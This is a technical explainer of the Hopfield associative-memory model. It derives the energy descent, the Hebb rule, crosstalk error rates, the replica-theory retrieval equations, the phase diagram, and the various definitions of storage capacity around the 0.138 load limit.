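# The Hopfield model and its spin-glass transition as a reference point for learned feature networks

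## How a Hopfield network stores and recalls patterns

The Hopfield model, or Hopfield network, is a mathematical model of associative memory. It consists of many two-valued neurons, each connected to every other, and stores patterns (configurations of all the neurons) in the strengths of those connections. If the network starts from a damaged copy of one pattern and its neurons update one at a time, it recovers the original under favourable conditions. John Hopfield proposed the model in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (1982), and he shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with Geoffrey Hinton.

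The model attracted physicists because its equations are those of a spin glass, a type of disordered magnet that they already had tools to analyse. Like a magnet, the network has distinct phases. It recalls random patterns reliably up to about 0.138 patterns per neuron. Above that load, it freezes into disordered states that resemble none of them. Researchers now compare this transition with the behaviour of networks that learn their weights from data. Those weights encode features, which are recurring components of the data, such as an edge in an image. How far the comparison holds depends on details of the original model, most of which a reader can check by hand.

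### Neurons, couplings and energy

In a network of $N$ neurons, neuron $i$ has a state $s_i$, which is $+1$ if the neuron fires and $-1$ if it is silent. Physicists call such a variable a spin because it originally represented an atom's magnetic moment, pointing up or down. Each pair of neurons has a coupling $J_{ij}$, which can be positive or negative. The couplings are symmetric ($J_{ij}=J_{ji}$), and no neuron acts on itself ($J_{ii}=0$). The couplings stay fixed while the spins change.

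At any moment the other neurons exert a field on neuron $i$:

$$h_i=\sum_{j\neq i}J_{ij}\,s_j .$$

The network updates one neuron at a time, using the latest states to compute the neuron's field and then setting its state to the sign of that field. If the field is exactly zero, the neuron keeps its state.

Each update looks only at one neuron, so it is not obvious that the network as a whole ever comes to rest. It does, and the proof runs through a single number, the energy:

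$$E=-\frac12\sum_{i\neq j}J_{ij}\,s_i s_j .$$

A pair with a positive coupling contributes less energy when its two spins agree, and a pair with a negative coupling contributes less when they differ. The factor of one half corrects for counting each pair twice. Now single out neuron $i$. Because the couplings are symmetric, all the terms that contain $s_i$ add up to $-s_i h_i$, and $h_i$ does not itself depend on $s_i$. If the update flips the neuron, this contribution changes sign, so the energy changes by

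$$\Delta E = 2\,s_i h_i ,$$

where $s_i$ is the old state. But the neuron flips only if its old state had the opposite sign to its field, which makes $s_i h_i$ negative. Every flip therefore lowers the energy, and an update without a flip leaves it alone. The network has $2^N$ possible states, a finite number, so the descent must end in a state where no single update changes anything. If the network also returns to that state after small disturbances, the state is an attractor, and the starting states that lead to it make up its basin of attraction.

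The convergence proof is narrower than it looks, as Dehghani stresses in *Memory as an Energy Landscape* (2026). It requires symmetric couplings. If neuron 2 acts on neuron 1 with a positive weight while neuron 1 acts on neuron 2 with a negative one, neuron 1 keeps copying neuron 2, neuron 2 keeps taking the opposite of neuron 1's state, and the pair never settles. The proof also requires neurons to update one at a time. Two neurons with a symmetric negative coupling that both start at $+1$ and update together flip between $-1$ and $+1$ forever. When both conditions hold, the proof guarantees only that the network reaches a local minimum of the energy. Whether that minimum is related to a stored memory depends on the couplings.

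### The Hebb rule and the one-pattern ferromagnet

Physicists who study magnets usually start from the couplings and look for the states of lowest energy. Haim Sompolinsky, one of the theorists who later solved the model, told Physics Today, for *Nobel Prize highlights neural networks' physics roots* (2024), that the 1982 paper did the opposite. It started from the states one wants and asked which couplings would make them minima. The answer was a rule that earlier models of associative memory already contained:

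$$J_{ij}=\frac1N\sum_{\mu=1}^{P}\xi_i^{\mu}\,\xi_j^{\mu}\qquad (i\neq j).$$

Here $P$ is the number of patterns and $\xi_i^{\mu}$, either $+1$ or $-1$, is the value of neuron $i$ in pattern $\mu$. Each pattern adds $1/N$ to the coupling between two neurons if they have the same value in it, and subtracts $1/N$ if they differ. This is called the Hebb rule, after the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that a connection strengthens when the neurons at its two ends are active together. The rule sets the weights in one step from the patterns alone, without reducing an error as modern training does.

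Dehghani notes that threshold neurons date from 1943, and that by the early 1970s Shun-ichi Amari, James Anderson and Teuvo Kohonen had all developed recurrent or correlation-based associative memories. Hopfield contributed the energy function, and with it the picture of recall as a descent to the nearest minimum.

To measure how close the network is to pattern $\mu$, physicists use the overlap

$$m_\mu=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\xi_i^{\mu}s_i ,$$

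which is 1 when the state equals the pattern, $-1$ when every spin is reversed, and near 0 for an unrelated state. Each wrong spin costs $2/N$. Putting the Hebb rule into the energy gives a compact expression:

$$E=-\frac N2\sum_{\mu=1}^{P}m_\mu^2+\frac P2 .$$

Low energy therefore means large squared overlaps. Because the overlaps are squared, a pattern and its inverse have the same energy, so storing a pattern also stores its inverse. Because the energy sums over patterns, a state can also lower its energy by partly matching several of them. For example, a state that takes the majority value of three patterns at each neuron has an overlap of one half with each, and it can also be a local minimum, though a shallower one than a stored pattern.

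The case $P=1$ is worth doing exactly. Define a new variable $\sigma_i=\xi_i s_i$, which is $+1$ wherever the neuron agrees with the pattern and $-1$ wherever it does not. Then $J_{ij}s_is_j=\sigma_i\sigma_j/N$, and the pattern drops out of the energy altogether:

$$E=-\frac1{2N}\sum_{i\neq j}\sigma_i\sigma_j .$$

This is the textbook ferromagnet in which every spin interacts equally with every other. All its couplings are positive, and its two lowest states have all spins up or all spins down. In the original variables, these states are the pattern and its inverse. So a network with one stored pattern has no real disorder, however irregular the pattern may look. *A walk in the statistical mechanical formulation of neural networks* (2014) builds the Hopfield model this way, starting with the uniform magnet, then moving to one pattern and finally to the sum over many. The change of variables,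 known as the Mattis transformation, also works when other patterns are present, so it appears again below.

Ferromagnets are also the easiest place to meet temperature and phases. So far the updates have been deterministic. At a temperature $T$ they become random, with a bias towards the sign of the field:

$$\Pr(s_i=+1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2h_i/T}} .$$

As $T$ goes to zero, this rule becomes the earlier deterministic one, and at very high $T$ each update is almost equally likely to give either value. In a model of neurons, $T$ only sets how noisy the updates are and does not represent heat. Over a long run, the network visits each state with a probability proportional to $e^{-E/T}$, so it spends most of its time at low energy without getting stuck there.

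In the one-pattern network, every neuron feels a field of about $m\xi_i$, where $m$ is the overlap with the pattern. Its average agreement with the pattern is then $\tanh(m/T)$. Since $m$ is itself that average, it must satisfy $m=\tanh(m/T)$. For $T$ above 1, the only solution is $m=0$, and the network has no lasting resemblance to the pattern. Below 1, a pair of non-zero solutions appears, with $m\approx\pm0.53$ at $T=0.9$ and $m\approx\pm0.96$ at $T=0.5$. A phase is a range of conditions over which a large system behaves in qualitatively the same way, and a phase transition is the boundary between two phases. An order parameter is a measurable average that distinguishes the phases, as $m$ does here. The boundary is sharp only in the limit of infinitely many neurons, and in a network of a hundred the change is gradual.

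### Two patterns in eight neurons

A network small enough for pencil and paper shows the rule at work. Take $N=8$ and store

A = (+ + + + − − − −) and B = (+ − + − + − + −).

The patterns agree in four places and differ in four, so their overlap is zero. The Hebb rule gives two neurons a coupling of $+2/8$ if they agree in both patterns and $-2/8$ if they differ in both. If they agree in one pattern and differ in the other, the contributions cancel and the coupling is zero. Neuron 1 thus interacts only with neuron 3 (at $+2/8$) and with neurons 6 and 8 (at $-2/8$ each).

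Start from A with the first spin flipped, that is from (− + + + − − − −). The field on neuron 1 is

$$h_1=\tfrac28\,(s_3-s_6-s_8)=\tfrac28\,(1+1+1)=\tfrac68 ,$$

and the field on neuron 3, which does feel the wrong spin, is

$$h_3=\tfrac28\,(s_1-s_6-s_8)=\tfrac28\,(-1+1+1)=\tfrac28 .$$

The rest go the same way.

| Neuron | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern A | + | + | + | + | − | − | − | − |
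| Pattern B | + | − | + | − | + | − | + | − |
| Starting state | − | + | + | + | − | − | − | − |
| Field | +6/8 | +6/8 | +2/8 | +6/8 | −6/8 | −2/8 | −6/8 | −2/8 |

The field at every neuron has the same sign as A, so one pass through the network flips neuron 1, leaves the other seven unchanged, and restores the pattern, whatever order the neurons update in. The flip lowers the energy from $-1.5$ to $-3$, a change of $2s_1h_1=-2\times 6/8=-1.5$. At nonzero temperature the repair is no longer certain. Neuron 1 takes the correct state with probability 99.8% at $T=0.25$ and 82% at $T=1$.

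The error in neuron 1 leaves neurons 3, 6 and 8 with fields of only $2/8$ in their favour, because they are the ones that interact with neuron 1. If neuron 3 is wrong as well, the starting state becomes (− + − + − − − −), which is two flips from A and two flips from the inverse of B. This state is on the edge of a basin of attraction, so the result depends on the update order. If neuron 1 or 3 updates before neurons 6 and 8, the network returns to A. If neuron 6 or 8 updates first, it ends in the inverse of B.

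A and B do not disturb each other because the eight neurons fall into two groups, {1, 3, 6, 8} and {2, 4, 5, 7}, with no coupling between them. Each group is a four-neuron version of the one-pattern ferromagnet and can settle in two ways, so the network has four stable states: A, B and their inverses. Each of the 256 possible starting states leads to one of these four. The same split happens with any two patterns, because the neurons where the patterns agree never interact with the neurons where they differ.

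Conflicts between couplings first appear with three patterns. Consider three neurons whose values in the three patterns are (+ + +), (+ + −) and (+ − −). Neurons 1 and 2 agree in two of the three patterns, as do neurons 2 and 3, so both pairs have coupling $+1/N$. Neurons 1 and 3 agree in only one pattern, so their coupling is $-1/N$. The energy of each pair is lowest if 1 matches 2, 2 matches 3, and 1 differs from 3, but no assignment of spins satisfies all three conditions. Physicists call such a conflict frustration.

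A spin glass is a magnet whose spins interact through random couplings. The term first referred to dilute alloys such as iron in gold. Quanta Magazine's *The Strange Physics That Gave Birth to AI* describes how David Sherrington and Scott Kirkpatrick turned these alloys into a solvable model in 1975 by letting every spin interact with every other through a random coupling. The randomness is quenched, which means that it stays fixed as the spins change. At low temperature the spins freeze in a disordered arrangement, and the energy has many local minima. A Hopfield network that stores many random patterns resembles a spin glass because each of its couplings is a sum of many random signs.

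Frustration has a mild effect when the number of patterns $P$ stays small and fixed as $N$ grows. *Associative Memory and the Hopfield Model*, a set of MIT lecture notes, shows that the transition then remains at $T=1$, as for a single pattern, and that just below it the network settles on one pattern rather than a blend of several. The problem is harder when $P$ grows in proportion to $N$. The ratio $\alpha=P/N$ is called the load.

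### Hopfield's simulations

Hopfield had no theory of that case in 1982, so he simulated networks of 30 and 100 neurons. He stored random patterns, reasoning that an efficient preprocessor would make real inputs look random anyway. He started each network exactly at a stored pattern, let it run until nothing changed, and counted the spins that had flipped. With 5 patterns in 100 neurons, the patterns were almost always stable. With 15, about half ended in a stable state with fewer than five errors, and the others moved to states quite unlike the starting point. From results like these, he put the limit at about $0.15N$ patterns.

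Hopfield tested recall with 5 patterns stored in 30 neurons. From random starting states, about 85% of runs ended in a stored pattern or its inverse, 10% ended in stable states "of no obvious meaning", and 5% ended very near a stored pattern. When he flipped up to five spins in a pattern, the network reached the nearest stored pattern more than 90% of the time. With twelve spins flipped, it did so 20% of the time, twice the rate expected by chance.

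Hopfield's estimate of $0.15N$ is close to the $0.138N$ that theory later produced, partly by luck. His neurons took the values 0 and 1, with a threshold of zero, and this coding is noisier than $\pm1$. Substituting $(s_j+1)/2$ for the state of each neuron makes the field half the $\pm1$ field plus half a random offset, the sum of all the couplings into that neuron. The offset is as large as the interference from the other patterns, so the variance of the noise doubles. Hopfield noted that $\pm1$ neurons, or well-chosen thresholds, would double the number of patterns at a given accuracy. His networks were therefore worse than the standard model, but their small size and a lenient criterion for errors probably made them look better.

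Hopfield also tested how much the model's idealisations matter. When he replaced every coupling by its sign alone, 9 patterns in 100 neurons gave about as many errors as 12 had before. A noise calculation gives a similar reduction, multiplying the number of patterns by $2/\pi$. When he removed one direction of each connection, which breaks the symmetry that the energy argument depends on, the error rate rose but the network still found stable states. Similar patterns were a bigger problem. Two random patterns of 100 neurons differ in about 50 places. Pairs that differed in 30 places were usually still stable. At 20, the two minima were mostly distinct but displaced from where they should be, and at 10 they often fused into one. Yampolskaya and Mehta explain in *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology* (2025) that the Hebb rule makes more errors and stores fewer patterns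 when the patterns resemble each other, as items in real data tend to.

### Crosstalk among many patterns

A short calculation gives the size of the interference for $\pm1$ neurons and random patterns, whose entries are fair coin tosses. For a large network of $N$ neurons that stores $P=\alpha N$ such patterns and starts exactly in one of them, the quantity to calculate is the probability that a given neuron flips at its first update.

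The Mattis transformation simplifies the question. Multiply every spin, and every pattern, by the pattern under test. That pattern becomes all plus, and the others remain sequences of fair coin tosses, because a random sign times a fixed sign is still a random sign. (A careful version of this step, for one pattern added to a network that already holds many, is a lemma in *Existence of the thermodynamic limit for the Hopfield model* (2026).) A neuron now makes an error if its field comes out negative. With $\xi$ standing for the transformed patterns, the field is

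$$h_i=\frac{N-1}{N}+\frac1N\sum_{\mu\ge2}\sum_{j\neq i}\xi_i^{\mu}\,\xi_j^{\mu} .$$

The first term is the signal from the pattern under test and is practically 1. The double sum is the crosstalk from the other stored patterns. Its $(P-1)(N-1)$ terms are independent and equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$, so the variance of the sum equals the number of terms. After division by $N$, the variance of the crosstalk is $(P-1)(N-1)/N^2$, which is approximately $\alpha$ for large $N$.

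A sum of so many small independent terms follows the bell curve, so the field is a Gaussian variable with mean 1 and variance $\alpha$. The chance that it falls below zero is

$$P_{\text{err}}=\frac12\,\mathrm{erfc}\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\alpha}}\right),$$

where erfc, the complementary error function, measures the area in the tails of a Gaussian. For a network of 1,000 neurons the formula gives these figures:

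| Load α | Patterns stored | Chance that a neuron flips at its first update | Expected wrong spins per pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 50 | 0.0004% | 0.004 |
| 0.10 | 100 | 0.08% | 0.8 |
| 0.138 | 138 | 0.36% | 3.6 |
| 0.185 | 185 | 1.0% | 10 |

*Learning About Learning* (Caprioti, Haas and colleagues, 2026) places the 1% error mark at $0.15N$ and credits the figure to Hopfield. That figure comes from Hopfield's simulations, whereas the formula above, which the paper also uses, gives $0.185N$.

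At a load of 0.138, where recall actually fails, the calculation gives fewer than four wrong spins in a thousand. The calculated error rate also rises smoothly through this load, with no sign of the failure. The calculation is correct, but it covers only one update from a perfect starting state. *Deterministic Hopfield Networks*, a textbook chapter, treats the result as only a lower bound on the errors in the long run, because one error makes later errors more likely.

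Four wrong spins in a thousand barely weaken the signal, reducing the overlap with the right pattern from 1 to 0.992. But the spins that flip are the ones that the other patterns, taken together, pushed hardest in the wrong direction, so flipping them brings the network's state slightly closer to those patterns. This increases the overlaps that make up the crosstalk. Dehghani gives equations that include this feedback. One turn of the loop at $\alpha=0.138$ raises the variance of the noise by about 12%, which lifts the error rate from 0.36% to about 0.56%. Those extra errors raise the noise again. At low load the increases shrink quickly and the network settles a few spins away from the pattern. At higher load they need not shrink, and then the errors spread until little of the pattern is left. The outcome depends on the whole sequence of updates, and the one-step formula covers only the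 beginning.

Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky solved the model a few years after Hopfield's paper, using methods from spin-glass theory. Physicists call the model exactly solvable because of this work, although the solution is not a mathematical proof. Even the claim that the free energy per neuron, which determines the phases, approaches a definite limit as the network grows at fixed load needed a separate rigorous treatment, given in *Existence of the thermodynamic limit for the Hopfield model*.

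Researchers compare learned networks with the Hopfield model because it is exactly solvable, which gives them a definite prediction to compare with measurements of a trained network. They also use it because many patterns share its weights, as many features share the weights of a trained network.

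## The retrieval phase and the load at which it ends

Errors and crosstalk feed back on each other, so the network can recall a pattern only if it has a state near that pattern in which the two are consistent. Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky worked out when such a state exists in papers from 1985 to 1987. Their solution describes a very large network by three averages, which satisfy three equations.

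### Three averages and their equations

The first average is the overlap $m$ with the pattern the network is recalling. At nonzero temperature the spins keep flipping, so the theory replaces each spin's momentary value with its time average, the magnetisation $\langle s_i\rangle$.

The second is the freezing parameter,

$$q=\frac1N\sum_i\langle s_i\rangle^2 ,$$

which is 0 if every spin spends equal time up and down and 1 if no spin ever flips. A network can freeze into a state that resembles no stored pattern, so $q$ can be positive while $m$ is zero.

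The third, $r$, measures the strength of the crosstalk through the overlaps with all the patterns that the network is not recalling:

$$r=\frac1\alpha\sum_{\mu\ge2}\langle m_\mu\rangle^2 .$$

Each of these overlaps is of order $1/\sqrt N$, but there are about $\alpha N$ of them. If the state is fully frozen and resembles the other patterns only by chance, each squared overlap averages $1/N$ and $r$ equals 1. A value above 1 means that the state has moved towards the other patterns.

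The lecture notes from MIT reach the equations by extending the crosstalk calculation. After the Mattis transformation, the field on a neuron is a signal $m$ plus Gaussian noise of variance $\alpha r$. (The one-step calculation is the special case $m=r=1$.) A spin in a field $h$ has the magnetisation $\tanh(h/T)$. Averaging this quantity and its square over the neurons gives the first two equations, in which $z$ is a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and variance 1 and the brackets denote an average over it:

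$$m=\Big\langle\tanh\frac{m+z\sqrt{\alpha r}}{T}\Big\rangle_z ,\qquad q=\Big\langle\tanh^2\frac{m+z\sqrt{\alpha r}}{T}\Big\rangle_z .$$

At zero load the noise vanishes, and the first equation becomes the $m=\tanh(m/T)$ of the one-pattern ferromagnet.

The third equation contains the feedback. Suppose that the network has a small chance overlap with one of the other patterns. The overlap adds a weak field towards that pattern at every neuron, and the neurons partly give way to it. On average, a neuron's magnetisation changes by $C=(1-q)/T$ per unit of field, so the overlap grows by a fraction $C$ of itself. The growth adds more field, which produces growth of $C^2$, and so on. The sum $1+C+C^2+\dots$ equals $1/(1-C)$. Since the chance overlap had a variance of $q/N$ to begin with, the result is

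$$r=\frac{q}{(1-C)^2},\qquad C=\frac{1-q}{T}.$$

The one-step calculation stops at the first term of this series.

### What the replica method does

Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky used the replica method instead. It gives the same three equations and also the free energy, $F=-T\ln Z$, where $Z$ is the sum of $e^{-E/T}$ over all states of the network. When the equations have several solutions, the one with the lowest free energy is the equilibrium state, which the network would reach given unlimited time.

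The stored patterns are quenched disorder, so we need the average of $\ln Z$ over the random choice of patterns. Coolen (2000) gives the full calculation in *Statistical Mechanics of Recurrent Neural Networks I. Statics*.

1. Averaging a logarithm is hard and averaging a power is much easier, so the method starts from the identity $\overline{\ln Z}=\lim_{n\to0}\frac1n\ln\overline{Z^n}$, where the bar denotes the average over patterns. When $n$ is a whole number, $Z^n$ describes $n$ copies of the network, called replicas, which have the same couplings and do not interact.

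2. Next comes the average over the patterns that the network is not recalling. Because all the copies share these patterns, averaging over them ties the copies together. The result depends on the spins only through the overlaps between pairs of copies, $q_{ab}=\frac1N\sum_i s_i^a s_i^b$. Every pattern contributes the same factor, $[\det(1-Q/T)]^{-1/2}$, where $Q$ is the table of all the $q_{ab}$.

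3. For given values of the $q_{ab}$, the neurons no longer interact with one another. A sum over $2^{nN}$ states shrinks to a problem about one neuron in $n$ copies. In a very large network, one set of values for the overlaps dominates everything else, and it is the set at which the free energy is stationary.

4. To find that set, the theorist guesses its form. The simplest guess is replica symmetry, in which every pair of copies has the same overlap $q$.

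5. The formulas now contain $n$ as an ordinary number, and $n$ can go to zero. The outcome is a free energy that depends on $m$, $q$ and $r$. Setting its derivatives to zero gives the three equations above.

Several of these steps lack a mathematical justification. The method extends a formula for whole numbers of copies to zero copies, and it swaps the order of the limits of infinitely many neurons and zero copies. Replica symmetry is also a guess, but we can test it within the method, and it fails at low temperature.

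### Zero temperature

The equations simplify for the deterministic network. As $T$ goes to zero, each tanh becomes a sign and $q$ goes to 1, while $C$ stays finite. A tiny extra field flips only the neurons whose own field is almost zero, so $C$ is now twice the density of neurons at zero field. All three unknowns depend on one ratio of signal to noise, $x=m/\sqrt{2\alpha r}$:

$$m=\mathrm{erf}(x),\qquad C=\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi\alpha r}}\;e^{-x^2},\qquad r=\frac1{(1-C)^2}.$$

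Here erf is the error function, which equals $1-\mathrm{erfc}$. Eliminating $C$ and $r$ leaves a single equation:

$$\mathrm{erf}(x)-\frac{2x}{\sqrt\pi}\,e^{-x^2}=x\sqrt{2\alpha}.$$

It is easiest to pick a value of $x$ in the equation and compute the load. For $x=1.5$, the error function is 0.966 and the second term is 0.178, which leaves 0.788. Dividing by 1.5 gives $\sqrt{2\alpha}=0.525$, so $\alpha=0.1379$. The overlap $m$ is 0.966, so $(1-m)/2$, or 1.7%, of the neurons are wrong. The load is 0.091 for $x=1$ and 0.114 for $x=2$. The largest load is 0.1379, at $x\approx1.51$, where 1.63% of neurons are wrong. Above this load, the only solution is $x=0$, where the overlap with the pattern is zero.

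The final error is more than four times the one-step error at the same load. The table, calculated from the equations above, shows how this difference grows.

| Load α | Wrong after one step | Wrong in the final state | Crosstalk strength r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0004% | 0.0004% | 1.00 |
| 0.10 | 0.08% | 0.10% | 1.04 |
| 0.13 | 0.28% | 0.64% | 1.21 |
| 0.1379 | 0.35% | 1.63% | 1.49 |

Most of the increase in error comes from the stronger crosstalk. At the load limit, the drop in signal from 1 to 0.967 would by itself raise the error from 0.35% to only about 0.46%. But $C$ has reached 0.18, so the feedback loop amplifies each unwanted overlap by 22% and the noise variance by 49%.

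Below the limit, each load has two solutions with a positive overlap. At a load of 0.13, one has 0.64% of neurons wrong and the other 3.3%. *Capacity of the Hebbian-Hopfield network associative memory* (Stojnic, 2024) explains the second one. It derives the lowest energy among all states in which a given fraction of neurons disagree with the pattern. As that fraction grows from zero, this energy falls to a minimum, rises to a maximum, then falls again towards the disordered states. The first solution is the minimum and the second is the maximum. They move towards each other as the load increases and merge at 0.1379. Above that load, the energy falls all the way from the pattern to the glass. Recall ends with a jump because the minimum still has over 98% of neurons correct when it disappears.

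Because all patterns share the same couplings and are statistically alike, retrieval fails for all of them together. If patterns are added past the limit, the network loses nearly everything it had stored, including the earliest patterns. Physicists call this the blackout catastrophe.

Above the limit, the network's state can still come close to a stored pattern before moving away. *Transient dynamics of associative memory models* (2025) attributes this temporary recall to nearly flat regions of the energy landscape close to each pattern, which the state crosses slowly. The quality of this recall declines gradually as the load passes the limit, so an experiment that reads out the network after a few updates can miss the transition that the theory predicts for the final state.

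### The phase diagram

The full solution covers all loads and temperatures. *Mean-field message-passing equations in the Hopfield model and its generalizations* (Mézard, 2016) distinguishes three main phases: a paramagnetic phase at high temperature, a spin-glass phase at intermediate temperatures and at higher loads, and a retrieval phase at low temperature and low load.

In the paramagnetic phase, noise dominates, and both $m$ and $q$ are zero. It ends at the temperature

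$$T_g=1+\sqrt\alpha ,$$

which is 1.2 at a load of 0.04 and 1.37 at 0.138. Below $T_g$ the spins begin to freeze. The parameter $q$ grows smoothly from zero, so the transition is continuous. The overlap $m$ stays at zero, because no solution with a positive overlap exists above $T=1$. With many patterns stored, the network thus freezes before it can recall anything, and it freezes into a spin glass.

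Retrieval states appear abruptly at a lower temperature, $T_M$, with an overlap already well above zero. Expanding the three equations just below $T=1$ gives $T_M\approx1-1.95\sqrt\alpha$, or a maximum load of about $0.26\,(1-T)^2$. The MIT notes give $(1-T)^2$, which depends on $T$ correctly but is nearly four times too large, because their expansion neglects $q$ relative to $1-T$ although the two are of similar size. As the temperature falls to zero, the maximum load rises to 0.138.

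When the retrieval states first appear, they are only metastable. They are stable against small disturbances, but the spin glass has a lower free energy. The retrieval states have the lowest free energy only below a third temperature, $T_c$. Physicists often call the region below $T_c$ the ferromagnetic phase. At $T_c$, the equilibrium state changes abruptly from the spin glass to a retrieval state.

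| Line, from high to low temperature | What changes | Kind of transition | Consequence for recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| $T_g=1+\sqrt\alpha$ | $q$ grows from zero | Continuous | None; the network freezes without recalling a pattern |
| $T_M$ | States near the patterns appear | Abrupt | Recall becomes possible from a good enough cue |
| $T_c$ | These states become the lowest | Abrupt at equilibrium | None for a network that starts near a pattern |

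The last line, $T_c$, matters less than its place in the theory suggests, because a large network that starts in a metastable state stays there even if a lower state exists elsewhere. The energy barrier around the metastable state grows in proportion to $N$, so at a fixed temperature the time to escape grows exponentially with $N$. At zero temperature the network cannot climb the barrier at all. Crossing below $T_c$ also does not make the network find a pattern by itself. Coolen shows that at any positive load the spin-glass solution remains stable against a small shift towards a single pattern at every temperature below $T_g$, so a starting state needs a certain minimum overlap with a pattern to reach it. With only a few patterns stored, there is no such threshold, and any starting state leads to one with some overlap.

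The load at which $T_c$ reaches zero follows from a short calculation. The energy formula of the Hopfield model makes the depth of a state proportional to the sum of its squared overlaps with all the patterns. For a stored pattern, this sum is very nearly $1+\alpha$, where 1 comes from the pattern itself and $\alpha$ from chance overlaps with the rest. For the best state that is unrelated to any single pattern, the replica-symmetric theory gives $(\sqrt{2/\pi}+\sqrt\alpha)^2$. The two are equal when

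$$\sqrt\alpha=\frac{1-2/\pi}{2\sqrt{2/\pi}}\approx0.228 ,$$

which is a load of 0.0519, often shortened to 0.05 or 0.051. So at zero temperature, a network of 1,000 neurons has its stored patterns as lowest states up to 51 patterns. From there to about 138, the patterns are still stable but glassy states lie below them. Beyond 138 only the glass is left.

Simulations of moderate size reproduce this phase diagram with less sharp boundaries. Erazo, Acevedo and Ingrosso (2026), in *The dimensionality of the Hopfield model*, simulated networks of 1,024 neurons, starting from either a random state or one whose overlap with a pattern was 0.9. At a load of 0.04 and a temperature of 0.4, the network kept an overlap close to 1. At $T=0.7$, which is in the spin-glass region, it settled into a state that partly matched several patterns. The overlap also fell smoothly with temperature, whereas the theory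 for infinite networks predicts a jump.

Their measurement of $q$ was wrong at $T=1.0$, where the theory gives about 0.17 but the simulation gave nearly zero. In a network of this size the state occasionally flips to its inverse, and the time averages of the spins then cancel. They kept the network small because a larger one, started from a random state, would have taken too long to find a pattern, even in the region where patterns are the lowest states.

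### Several meanings of capacity

The capacity of a Hopfield network depends on what counts as successful recall. *Dynamic Capacity Estimation in Hopfield Networks* (2017) contrasts two definitions. Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky define capacity as the load up to which the network recalls nearly all its patterns, with a few wrong bits in each. Robert McEliece, Edward Posner, Eugene Rodemich and Santosh Venkatesh asked in 1987 how many random patterns a network can recall with every bit correct. The number of patterns grows in proportion to $N$ under the first definition and more slowly, as $N/\ln N$, under the second.

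The one-step error formula is enough to derive the second. A pattern is exactly stable if no neuron flips at its first update. In that case no errors exist to feed back, and the first step is also the last. For small loads, the formula simplifies to

$$P_{\text{err}}\approx\sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{2\pi}}\;e^{-1/(2\alpha)} .$$

For a given pattern to be free of errors, the expected number of wrong neurons, $N P_{\text{err}}$, must be small. Up to slowly varying factors, this requires $1/(2\alpha)>\ln N$, or $P<N/(2\ln N)$. For all $P$ patterns to be free of errors at once, $PN P_{\text{err}}$ must be small, which doubles the logarithm and halves the maximum $P$ to $N/(4\ln N)$.

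A third definition, which mathematicians have used because it is easier to handle, requires an energy barrier around the pattern, so that the rim of the well is higher than the pattern itself. Stojnic puts the limit under this definition at a load of 0.1295, slightly below the load at which the well disappears.

| What counts as success | Limit | N = 1,000 | N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every bit of every pattern is stable | $N/(4\ln N)$ | 36 | 18,000 |
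| Every bit of a given pattern is stable | $N/(2\ln N)$ | 72 | 36,000 |
| Patterns are the lowest states | $0.0519N$ | 51 | 52,000 |
| A barrier higher than the pattern surrounds it | $0.1295N$ | 129 | 129,000 |
| A stable state exists with over 98% of bits correct | $0.138N$ | 138 | 138,000 |

The order of the rows depends on the size of the network. As the load increases in a network of 1,000 neurons, a typical pattern stops being a lowest state before it stops being exactly stable. In a network of a million neurons, it loses exact stability first. The logarithmic limits describe very large networks and are somewhat low for 1,000 neurons, where storing 72 patterns gives an expected number of wrong neurons per pattern of about 0.1.

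*A mathematical analysis of hierarchical Hopfield models* (2026) still gives both scalings, one for perfect recall and one for nearly perfect recall. A claim that another kind of network stores "more than a Hopfield network" may therefore compare perfect recall in one network with nearly perfect recall in the other. All these limits apply to the Hebb rule, but weights optimised for the patterns can store up to two random patterns per neuron.

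### How firm the number 0.138 is

The calculation behind 0.1379 assumes replica symmetry, and that assumption fails at zero temperature. The failure shows in the entropy, the logarithm of the number of states that the network visits, which cannot be negative when the states are discrete. The replica-symmetric entropy per neuron at zero temperature is

$$S=-\frac{\alpha}{2}\left[\ln(1-C)+\frac{C}{1-C}\right],$$

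which is negative for every positive $C$. At a load of 0.138, however, it is only about $-0.0014$ for the retrieval state, against $-0.07$ for the spin glass. The symmetric theory is thus a good approximation near a pattern and a much poorer one in the glass. A separate stability test in Coolen's calculation agrees with this. The replica-symmetric spin glass is unstable everywhere below $T_g$, and the retrieval state only at very low temperatures.

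In 1994, H. Steffan and Reimer Kühn repeated the calculation with broken replica symmetry, which allows the overlaps between copies to take more than one value. They found a limit of 0.138186 with one step of symmetry breaking and 0.138187 with two, a total change of 0.2% from the symmetric value of 0.137906. The load at which the patterns stop being the lowest states depends on the energy of the glass and changes much more, from 0.0519 to 0.0561 in Stojnic's calculation. The symmetric theory underestimates that energy, so the patterns remain the lowest states up to a higher load than it predicts.

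Stojnic (2024) checked the replica results by a different method, replacing the search for the lowest energy at a given distance from the pattern with an easier optimisation over independent random numbers, refined in successive levels. The first level gives a limiting load of 0.137906 and the second 0.138186, the same values as the replica calculations without and with one step of symmetry breaking. The fraction of wrong neurons at the limit rises only from 1.63% to 1.67%. The results rest on a duality theory that Stojnic developed in earlier papers, and the second level also requires solving a system of equations numerically. Because the two methods agree to six decimal places, an error in the replica result for the limiting load is unlikely.

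*Inertial Asynchronous Computation* (2026) gives the limit as 0.144 and credits it to Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky, whose equations give 0.138. The higher number probably comes from an early attempt to include broken replica symmetry, which the 1994 calculation superseded.

Simulations agree with the theory. Stojnic (2026), in *Capacity of the Hopfield-Hebbian dynamics with correlated patterns*, simulated networks of about 1,000 neurons that store several noisy copies of each pattern, and the results matched the calculated limits at every noise level. At zero noise the copies are identical, which gives the standard model with its limit of 0.138. Simulations of this size can confirm that limit to within a few per cent but cannot resolve the 0.2% difference between the symmetric and corrected theories.

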